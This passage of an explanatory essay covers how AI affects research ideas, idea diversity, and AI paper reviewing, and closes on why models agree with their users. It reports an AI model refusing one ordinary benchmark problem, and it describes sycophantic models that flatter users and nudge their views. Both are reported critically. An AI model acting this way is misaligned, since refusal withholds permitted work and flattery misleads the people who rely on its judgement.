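Newer models are much better at research than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. A model or a human expert proposed one experiment at a time on a machine-learning problem, a separate AI wrote the code and ran it, and the proposer saw the result before choosing the next. At least two experts attempted each of the eight problems, and the best expert attempt was the standard to beat. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the problems, reached comparable results 2.3 times as fast as the experts in computing time, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37).

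So the 2025 result is no longer good evidence of the quality of AI research ideas. It may still be relevant to judging proposals, because Opus 5.5 could drop an idea as soon as an experiment went badly. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, clear feedback. With such feedback, having many ideas is valuable again, because testing shows which ones work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all 2025 models, each proposed 50 ideas and ran them automatically. Many failed to run, but each model's best idea beat the solution it had started from.

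Without such a test, someone has to guess which ideas will work. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five current models predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, again Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and its predictions correlated with the results at about 0.7. By the formula used above, choosing the idea it rated highest from a long list would capture about 70% of the possible gain over an average idea. That figure is probably too high, because half of the changes were meant to make the program worse, and choosing among ideas that all aim to improve it should be harder. The models also saw the code, and the three strongest predicted less accurately when given only a description of the idea.

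Models can do much worse when they judge how good an idea sounds. For *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, propose 200 research ideas using only literature from before June 2023, and had Qwen3, a 2025 model, rate them. Jiang then scored the ideas on whether they resembled papers that appeared over the next 30 months, giving more credit for papers that were widely cited or accepted by leading conferences. Among the 100 ideas Llama had developed from specific papers, those that Qwen3 rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Among the other 100, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance.

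The overrated ideas were often what Jiang calls "grand but vague", such as proposals for unified frameworks. A game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems scored 8 out of 10 but matched no real paper. A specific proposal for making image generators more efficient scored a below-average 7.33 but closely anticipated one. The measure favours ideas that other researchers also had, so it would miss a brilliant idea that nobody pursued. Even so, a vague proposal has an advantage because it has fewer details that a reader could object to.

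*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 short research proposals from student teams, about half of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated proposals from teams with and without AI about equally, but GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the AI-assisted ones higher scores, especially for how widely they could apply. The two groups rarely worked on the same question, so the difference in GPT-4.1's scores may partly reflect their topics. Still, the result is a reason not to let one model's ratings decide which of another's ideas to keep. Human reviewers rated the proposals higher after a week's revision, with or without AI.

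Testing many of the ideas that people get from chatbots is easier than carrying out a research project. The parent liked the walking bus in the model's list, and other parents would probably rate it well in a survey. Whether it would work depends on details missing from the list, such as who would lead it in bad weather and whether families on the far side of the main road could join. She could learn a lot by asking ten families at the school gate whether they would send their children and which mornings they could help, and then trying it for a week.

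## Why AI-assisted ideas resemble one another

If the parent's neighbours ask the same model for ways to make the road safer, many of them will be offered the walking bus too. Each parent sees only her own list, so none can notice this loss of diversity across users, called homogenisation. Researchers find it by comparing many people's ideas.

### Measuring how much ideas differ

Most researchers start by turning each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compare two texts by treating their embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

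Researchers often define the diversity of a set of ideas as one minus the average similarity between pairs. Suppose one parent proposes a walking bus, another proposes a rota of adults who walk children to school together, and a third proposes speed humps. The first two ideas have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the speed humps. The average is 0.47, so diversity is 0.53. If the third parent had proposed a supervised walking group instead, every pair might have had a similarity of 0.8, and diversity would have been 0.2.

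These scores respond to wording as well as ideas. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit, but phrased it so differently that they scored only 0.37. A model's smart kettlebell and smart skipping rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. (The high score seems half right, since adding sensors and an app to gym equipment is arguably one idea used twice.)

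Rewording can also hide how similar ideas are. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, plan, write and revise stories in separate chains. Two chains produced the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Paraphrasing such stories can raise their measured diversity without changing their plots.

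Researchers can also measure similarity by sorting ideas into categories and counting how many a group covers, or by asking people. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had volunteers judge whether 105 pairs of answers differed in a way that would matter to a user. Embedding scores correlated with these judgements at about 0.8. Language models reached 0.90 or above when the researchers told them which kind of difference mattered for the task.

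### Better stories, narrower collection

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4 (a 2023 model), and some could get up to five. Six hundred other people then rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those written alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable they were. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained little.

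The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories.

The writers could not change the prompt sent to GPT-4, so everyone with the same topic drew on answers to the same one. Ordinary users word their requests differently and can ask for something else, which might weaken the effect.

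### Why a model repeats itself

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that AI models' answers become similar before the later stages of training, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. Many researchers blame those later stages for the sameness. The study took open models from 2024 and 2025 at successive stages of training and sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. For most questions, the answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after the first stage, in which the model only learns to follow instructions from examples.

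Fortier and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, a new metaphor. Their thousand or so training examples included one in which time is a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model still chose a river in 48% of cases and did not pick up the sandwich. It learned the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example, but a single river example was enough to make it choose rivers more often. The researchers conclude that the preference comes from the original training on text prediction, and that later training reveals and amplifies it. They tested only five topics this way, on one small model.

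Switching to another model may not make ideas much more varied. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compared people with three models from 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on short stories, phone slogans and uses for everyday objects. All three models produced less varied output than people on every task.

Newer models can produce less varied ideas than older ones. Deng and colleagues compared the first fitness product suggested by each person or in each AI session. On average, the ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories, those from ten sessions with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, covered 8.7, and those from ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, covered 4.2. The minimum is 3 because each idea receives three labels.

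### Whose idea it is

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether it makes a difference if people use a model without taking ideas from it. At the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, they recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting meal, a terrible film and a messy room. Each answer had two parts, "It feels like..." and "This is because...".

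One group worked alone. The second saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. The third wrote its own metaphors and then saw five explanations that GPT-4o had written for each. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to its group's other metaphors on the same subject, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

| | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined ideas |
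|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Using a statistical model that allows for differences between writers and subjects, Dong and Yakura estimate that the similarity of native speakers' metaphors rose by 0.036 when GPT-4o supplied the ideas, far more than chance would explain. When it refined ideas, the estimated rise was 0.007, which could easily be chance. But when they compared the metaphors together with the explanations, similarity rose in both AI groups, by 0.028 where GPT-4o supplied the ideas and by 0.046 where it refined them.

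The researchers conclude that refinement preserves people's ideas and makes only their expression more alike. The experiment's design almost guaranteed the first part, because people in the refinement group had settled on a metaphor before GPT-4o wrote anything, and it never proposed a different one. The experiment shows that people's ideas stay varied if they commit to one first, but not what happens when a chatbot responds to a draft by offering a better idea, as chatbots often do. The second part is doubtful because an explanation also gives the reason the metaphor fits, so some of the convergence may have come from people adopting the same reasons.

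Non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone, perhaps because they could draw on sayings from other languages. Their lead shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 when GPT-4o supplied the ideas, but the test for a change in the lead was inconclusive.

The story-writing chains also suggest that variety depends partly on who comes up with the idea. When a person wrote the plan and GPT-4 Turbo did everything else, the stories were more varied than all-AI stories, and readers found them about as creative. A person who only reviewed the AI's drafts added much less variety.

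Dong and Yakura also tried to reproduce the variety of people's metaphors using models alone. They gave three models a description of each writer, including age, education, first language and politics, and had the models answer as that person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) did best in the main comparison, recovering 75.3% of the unaided writers' diversity. Its metaphors were less varied than even those of people who had used GPT-4o's ideas. Making the models' word choices more random helped only up to a point. At the highest setting, about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish.

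### Why people take the ideas anyway

Dong and Yakura had 351 readers rate the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Taking GPT-4o's ideas raised scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points, and native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by nearly five. Refinement raised native speakers' scores by about three points on each but produced no detectable gain for non-native speakers. A writer who wants a high rating therefore does best by taking GPT-4o's ideas.

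The forty parents from the earlier example have a similar incentive. If one parent writes without the model, her letter drops from 7 out of 10 to 5, and the council gets perhaps one more remedy to consider, which benefits every family at the school about equally. She therefore has reason to use the model whatever the other 39 do. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma.

One might expect people to stop using a model once everyone else's work sounds like theirs. Azad and Baten formalise this by treating ideas as a resource that is worth less to each user as more people draw on it. Let Δ be how much more similar two of the model's ideas are than two people's ideas, and let *X* be the number of other people using the model for the same task. A user then loses a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ*X*) of the value she gets from being distinctive. If Δ is 0.2, she loses 18% with one other user and 86% with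 ten others.

The formula assumes that a difference in similarity scores roughly equals the chance that two ideas clash, but Azad and Baten did not measure whether it does. Even if the assumption holds, the user bears only the loss of her own distinctiveness, not the loss she causes to others. Losing distinctiveness could deter someone writing a slogan, but it only weakly deters the parent, who wants a safer road and doesn't much care whether her letter is distinctive.

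### Whether the missing ideas were any good

Perhaps AI-assisted ideas resemble one another only because the model leaves out bad ones. People make weak suggestions when they run out of good ones, and a collection without those suggestions would be less varied but better.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* tests whether the ideas AI leaves out are bad ones, using three kinds of writing: 8,685 college application essays from before ChatGPT, lists of unusual uses for objects, and advice to a student whose roommate steals food from the pizzeria where they both work. The researchers measured how far each human answer was from a set of 120 answers by GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model. If the model leaves out only bad ideas, the distant answers should have done worse. They did better on five of nine measures and about as well on the other four.

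Greater distance was most strongly associated with more creative essays (0.33 standard deviations for each standard deviation of distance) and more original advice (0.20). This is not very surprising, since being original largely means differing from the usual answers. The association with the quality of the advice was effectively zero (0.02). The essays also came only from students who were admitted and enrolled, so admissions officers had already filtered out many of the worst essays.

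The unusual ideas were probably about as good as the usual ones. Losing them would therefore hurt a group, because a second remedy that is as good as the first is more useful than another copy of the first. But unusual ideas may not do as well in every task. They did worse in the product study by Terwiesch and colleagues, perhaps because a product needs broad appeal.

AI use doesn't always narrow the range of ideas. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who adopted AI image generators contributed more novel ideas than those who didn't.

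### Whether better prompts restore diversity

Deng and colleagues came closest to making AI ideas as varied as people's. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They labelled every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, and counted the distinct combinations. People covered 208 and GPT-4o covered 89. When they gave GPT-4o the persona of a different fitness entrepreneur in each session, its total rose to 164. With ordinary personas (such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding) picked at random from a public collection, it reached 208, the same as for people.

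One proposed explanation is that different people know different things. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows the migration seasons, but a model blends everyone's knowledge and keeps starting from the same point. Giving the model a persona changes the starting point, but it also made the ideas within each session more repetitive. The repetition decreased when the model was also told to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then describe the products. With both changes, GPT-4o covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for an equal number of people. People who followed similar steps themselves did no better than before.

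Personas may have fallen short in the metaphor experiment because Dong and Yakura's consisted of survey answers such as income and political orientation, whereas Deng's usually included an occupation or a cause, which gives a model something to build on. The studies also used different measures. Deng and colleagues found that the gap between people and GPT-4o looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories. However, categories ignore every difference within a category, so they may miss some of the variety in human ideas.

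Neither explanation seems sufficient. Azad and Baten used thin personas, made from combinations of personality traits, and measured diversity with embeddings. The personas still helped in eight of nine cases, though they seldom brought a model up to the human level. With personas, the diversity of GPT-5.4's phone slogans rose from 18% of the human level to about 93%. The task probably matters a great deal, because a metaphor for a disgusting meal may depend on having eaten one, while a phone slogan doesn't depend on any particular experience.

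A prompt that works in an experiment may not work when people choose their own. Deng and colleagues gave every session a different persona, but if forty parents each tell the model to think like a famous inventor, their ideas may well converge again. Details that only one parent knows, such as the hedge at her corner, might keep ideas varied in the way different personas do, but none of these experiments tested that.

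Tools could do some of the coordinating. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, built one that asks a model the same question twelve times, maps its usual answers, and lets the user steer away from them with a slider. With Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, it raised measured diversity by 85% to 167%, though they designed it to raise that measure and only 16 people tried it. Still, it could show the parent that the walking bus is one of the model's stock answers. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tests giving each writer two assistants with different roles.

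### What sameness costs a group

Suppose each of the forty parents estimates how much traffic a closure would remove, and the council averages their estimates. If everyone's errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With no correlation, the forty estimates count as forty independent ones. If *r* is 0.3 because the parents all consulted the same model, they count as about three, and adding more parents can't raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Even if the model halved each parent's typical error, the average would be only as accurate as that of about thirteen independent, unaided estimates. The actual loss would be smaller, because real neighbours read the same local news and their errors would be somewhat correlated even without the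 model.

Sameness can also leave a group stuck. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups searched for a hidden word over ten rounds of ten guesses. Players saw how close each guess was in meaning, and each round began with the best guess from the round before as a hint. In groups made up entirely of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, only 37% of guesses were distinct, compared with 86% in games that one person played alone. The model kept guessing words close to the last hint even when the hint was poor, and the all-Gemini groups scored lowest.

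Groups that mixed people with Gemini did best overall, though their guesses were not the most varied (58% were distinct) and all-human groups had caught up by the end. People tended to explore, while Gemini followed up promising guesses. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1, another 2025 model, helped much less. A word-guessing game has one right answer and gives instant feedback, which a council seldom gets, but in both cases a group needs people to explore different ideas and then build on what they find.

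Convergence often does no harm. If two parents on opposite sides of the country tell their children the same bedtime story, neither family loses anything. People can also want convergence. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats repetitive output as the main failure in brainstorming, but Jain and colleagues point out that a factual question with one correct answer should get that answer every time, and that a mathematics problem allows different methods but not different results. In the Bocconi study, ChatGPT brought students' recommendations closer to those of experts, which a teacher might welcome.

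The parents will also have to agree eventually on what to ask for, since the council is unlikely to act on fifteen proposals at once, and forty letters making the same request are harder to ignore. Using the same model could be quite useful at that stage. It does more harm at the start, when someone still needs to bring up the hedge.

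## AI as a critic

The parent could also write her letter herself and then ask the model what is wrong with it. People find faults more easily in other people's arguments than in their own, so a critic should be useful, and she can ask a chatbot at eleven at night, when it's too late to ask a neighbour.

### Why people need critics

In 2011 Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason best in discussion with others. A speaker can start with a fairly weak argument, because if it fails to convince, the listener's objections will show her what to improve. That takes less effort than working out the best argument in advance. The listener has to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead him. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy about the arguments they produce and strict about other people's, especially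 when they disagree with the conclusion.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. In their first experiment, 237 Americans answered five logic problems online and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, along with their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented each person's real answer and argument as someone else's, and falsely told them they had given a different answer.

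About half of the participants (53%) later said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave similar figures (69% and 43%). In that experiment, people also gave a quick answer before writing any argument, and having to justify that answer didn't help them. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

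In the first experiment, the share of right answers among people who missed the switch rose from 41% to 62%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had told everyone who answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, so a group that kept the answers credited to them would have scored 59%. The people who noticed the switch had also tended to solve the problem correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who missed it weren't paying much attention. That might explain why they wrote weak arguments, but not why they did a better job of judging the same arguments a few minutes later.

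### Dissent on request

A critic who doesn't believe her own objections may be less useful. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared authentic dissenters, who hold the opposing view, with devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue for it. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Each participant favoured a low sum and read scripted messages from the other three, two of whom agreed with her. In some groups, the third argued for a high sum, either as his real opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases.

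Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the view they already held.

The other experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, tested whether a devil's advocate would work as well as an authentic dissenter if she was sincere. In some groups, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she argued, so she differed from an authentic dissenter only because she had been told to argue it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent led them to more solutions, and more creative ones. Nemeth thinks people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change her mind.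 As she put it in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

A model that lists objections on request is much like a devil's advocate. The parent knows it is objecting because she asked and would have defended her plan just as readily if asked. If Nemeth's result applies here, she may spend the next ten minutes thinking up replies and end up surer of the closure than before.

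I would expect it to carry over only partly, though neither experiment involved AI.

 

Nemeth kept the arguments the same to isolate the effect of sincerity, whereas a model may produce an objection that nobody the parent knows would have thought of. Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue that once people make the effort to understand a reason, its source should not affect how they judge it, just as a valid proof from a scoundrel is still valid. In an experiment they cite, people judged equally strong arguments about the same whether they highly trusted or highly distrusted the source. But they allow that the source can affect how much effort people make, which may have happened in Nemeth's groups.

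So an AI critic should be better at pointing out specific faults than at getting someone to rethink a whole position. If the model tells the parent that her letter gives no count of the cars, she can check the letter. If it argues that the council should spend the money on something else, she can easily dismiss that as the kind of objection she asked for. She can argue back, and the model, unlike an actor with a script, may change its answer, but often only because models tend to agree with their users (see the next section). Many users also have no authentic dissenter to turn to, so without an AI critic they would have no critic at all.

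### Errors that authors had missed

The largest tests of AI critics come from science, where other experts can often settle whether an objection is right. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) reports that asking a model to review a proof tends to produce superficial comments. The researchers got better reviews by telling Google's Gemini to check its own review for invented problems and then refine it. In one case, this exposed a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction achieved only statistical consistency, which allows rare exceptions. Human readers had at first missed this.

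Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) automates this kind of review. It divides a paper into segments, such as the theory and the experiments, and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate model runs then examine each segment closely, with the whole paper as context. A last step merges their reports, removes duplicates, and uses web searches to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

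Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, found 55.2% of the errors in a single call and 89.7% when it ran inside PAT. Google's advertised "34% improvement" is a gain of 34 percentage points, or ten more of the 29 errors. The comparison doesn't show how many false alarms accompanied these detections.

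Authors got an earlier version of PAT, built on the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, before the 2026 deadlines of STOC, a leading conference on computer science theory, and ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers for ICML. One author learned of "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing or adding seven or eight pages. In surveys, 11.6% of STOC respondents said PAT had found significant gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Among ICML respondents whose papers contained theory, the figure was 35.4%. Of the ICML respondents with experimental results, 31% said they ran new experiments because of the feedback.

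These are authors' own reports, and those the tool helped may have been more willing to answer. But an author who has rewritten a proof is well placed to know that it was broken and has little reason to invent the mistake.

### Satisfied authors and better papers

A critic can please authors and prompt revisions without improving the finished paper, so satisfaction, revision and quality should be measured separately. Even the satisfaction figures for Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) conflict. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) gave the first set, for STOC. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues gave different figures when they announced the ICML trial in *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, and later reported on that trial in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026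 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Google's paper on PAT has figures for both conferences.

| | Responses | Found it helpful | Said it made the paper clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC, Google's blog post | – | 97% | 81% |
| STOC, ICML announcement | – | 94% | 85% |
| STOC, Google's paper | 124 | 92.7% | 85.1% |
| ICML, retrospective | 869 | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| ICML, Google's paper | 733 | 90.7% | 87.0% |

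For STOC, the blog post counted only respondents who had agreed to let Google publish their feedback. The best figure is probably 92.7% of 124 respondents finding the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful. The 94% in the announcement differs by only about two people, so a slightly different cut-off or a few late responses could explain the gap.

The ICML figures are harder to reconcile, because both supposedly count people who answered "very" or "mostly" helpful. If the 733 people were among the 869, the higher percentage would mean about 665 satisfied authors and the lower one only about 637, which is impossible if both figures use the same definition. The lower figure is safer to use until someone explains the difference.

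Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. Only 55.8% of STOC respondents and 64.8% of ICML respondents thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Many authors were evidently happy with a critic they considered unreliable, which is reasonable if finding one real error is worth reading through many false ones. The tools have probably become more helpful, though. When Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave researchers comments by GPT-4, a 2023 model, on their papers, 57.4% found them helpful or very helpful.

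Whether people revise is a more objective measure. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, followed 31,020 manuscripts that researchers had posted on arXiv, a public archive, in the first half of 2024. They chose half of the manuscripts at random and emailed those researchers a link to comments from a 2024 language-model system. Over the next month, these manuscripts averaged 0.044 revisions, versus 0.039 for the rest. That is a 12.6% increase, but only about one extra revision for every 200 manuscripts.

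The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the comments may have had a larger effect on those who read them. But the control group received no email, and some authors may have revised only because a message reminded them of the paper. The increase was statistically clear only among groups that may have fewer colleagues to ask, such as early-career researchers and those in countries where English is not an official language. The experiment found hints of more substantive changes but didn't measure whether the papers got better.

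*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, sent reviewers private suggestions about comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in a randomly chosen control group. Reviewers adopted 17.7% of all the suggestions.

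Two researchers then compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. The team had picked these from reviews where the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure isn't representative of all updated reviews. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

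None of these trials had experts compare finished papers from authors who did and did not get AI criticism. That comparison matters because revision often helps anyway. The student proposals that Chen and colleagues studied improved over a week with or without AI. For now, the errors that authors confirmed and fixed are the best evidence of better papers, since repairing a broken proof improves a paper whatever the reviewers think. PAT's developers also point out that removing obvious faults can make a weak paper look stronger, so reviewers have to work harder to tell which papers are good.

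### What wrong and trivial objections cost

A model can write an objection in seconds, but a person may need hours to answer it. Jayaram and colleagues give an example of why authors can't just run a model many times and collect everything it finds. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical one, an author must check about a hundred to find a critical one. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 17 hours. PAT has a merging step partly to shorten the list.

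The AAAI conference tested AI criticism on an even larger scale in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones, using a frontier model and computing credits from OpenAI. Authors and committee members rated both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored better for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues (0.38) and making technical errors of their own (0.22).

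The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. In a separate test that supports this complaint, researchers planted 783 flaws in published papers. The system caught 64% of them overall but only 45% of those that concerned a paper's significance. An author who gets fifteen objections in no useful order has to rank them herself, and if she works down the list, she may spend her time on minor issues such as notation.

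A false objection wastes only time if the reader recognises it, but a reader who doesn't may spoil a correct argument. STOC warned authors on its *Experimental Program* page that PAT might wrongly flag steps that rely on results every specialist knows and nobody writes down. A specialist will see the mistake at once, but a student may rewrite a sound proof. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff report that authors readily separated the useful comments from the false ones. They attribute this to the authors' expertise, which the parent doesn't have in traffic.

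False objections can still be useful. The ICML organisers advised authors who disagreed with a comment to work out why and add the justification to the paper, since a human reviewer might have trouble at the same point. That is good advice for the two or three objections that a real reader is likely to share, but a one-page letter doesn't have room to answer fifteen.

### Revising to satisfy the critic

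In one example from the ICLR trial, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The model suggested asking how the method might be adapted to tasks such as object detection and what challenges would arise, and it supplied the wording. The reviewer pasted in both questions unchanged. The new comment is more specific, and blind raters would probably prefer it to the original, but it doesn't show that the reviewer had thought about object detection.

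Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama. After reading the model's reply that the paper already seemed to report results for Llama 2, he changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Perhaps he had meant Llama 3 all along, or perhaps he wanted to keep an objection that had just been answered.

A third reviewer had objected that some theorems relied on a strong assumption. The model asked why the assumption was a problem in this case. The reviewer replied with two earlier papers that had gone beyond it and suggested what the paper could add. It is hard to write that without understanding the objection, unless one has another model write it. The model had mostly asked this reviewer questions, whereas it had given the reviewer who wrote about images a finished sentence to paste. This seems likely to be why the reviewers responded differently, but three examples can't show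 that.

Authors can also revise a paper until an AI critic finds no more faults in it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of AI in research and reviewing, describes evidence that authors can use repeated feedback from an AI evaluator to get more favourable assessments without improving the paper's evidence. Someone could do this without intending to cheat, by fixing whatever the model mentions and asking again.

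### Whether criticism is safer than brainstorming

There is a good argument that criticism leads to fewer unintegrated ideas than brainstorming does. When the parent brainstorms, she has no answer of her own that conflicts with the model's, so she has little reason to judge it strictly. An objection conflicts with something she already believes, and work by Trouche and colleagues suggests that people judge arguments most carefully in that situation. The objection also concerns an idea she knows well. If the objection is that the cars will only move to the next street, she can check this against her counts, and working out an answer will help her understand her plan better.

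Yet "traffic evaporation" got into her letter when she asked the model to make a draft more persuasive. When a model detects a gap in an argument, it usually suggests something to fill it, often something more technical than anything on a brainstormed list. She understood "walking bus" as soon as she read it, but the sentence about traffic evaporation only hid from her the gap that the councillor found.

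Criticism may lead people to abandon good ideas, a risk that brainstorming mostly doesn't carry. Someone who drops a sound plan because of an objection they can't assess has replaced an idea they understood with one they don't understand.

An author may also read too much into a clean report. Suppose a draft has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and a critic finds 64% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 13%. With a critic that finds 90%, it falls to about 4%. A clean report from a good critic is therefore evidence that the draft is free of serious errors, and the leading models of late 2026 should provide better evidence than the systems in these trials. But it doesn't show that the author can explain what she has written.

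Criticism is probably safer than brainstorming when the model only states the problem and the person has to write the answer. When the model also supplies the answer, the risk is at least as high as in brainstorming. No experiment has compared the two directly, but Dong and Yakura's study of metaphors offers a hint. People who had GPT-4o refine their own metaphor may have kept the idea and borrowed some of the reasons for it, much as the parent did with her plan to close the street.

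## Agreement with the user and pull on the user's views

If the parent tells a model that she has worked on her closure plan for three weeks and asks whether it is any good, the model may say yes mainly because she clearly hopes it will. The model may also lean towards some view, such as that towns should discourage driving, and its suggestions may shift her letter towards that view without her noticing. In either case, she may think she has tested her plan when the model has repeated her own opinion or led her to adopt one she never examined.

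### Why models flatter their users

A sycophantic model flatters its user more than the facts support, and it can do this even while disagreeing with what the user said. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026; preprint October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

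The usual explanation for this tendency to agree is training on human ratings, and even a slight preference for agreement among raters is enough to produce it. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are otherwise equally good, and choose the more agreeable one 60% of the time. In the standard method, the scoring model will then rate the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training rewards high scores but also penalises drift from the language model's earlier behaviour, with weight β. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). A model that was equally likely to give either answer would then give the agreeable one 69% of the time if β were 0.5, and 98% of the time if it were 0.1. Real training is more complicated, because raters also reward accuracy and developers can tell them to mark flattery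 down.

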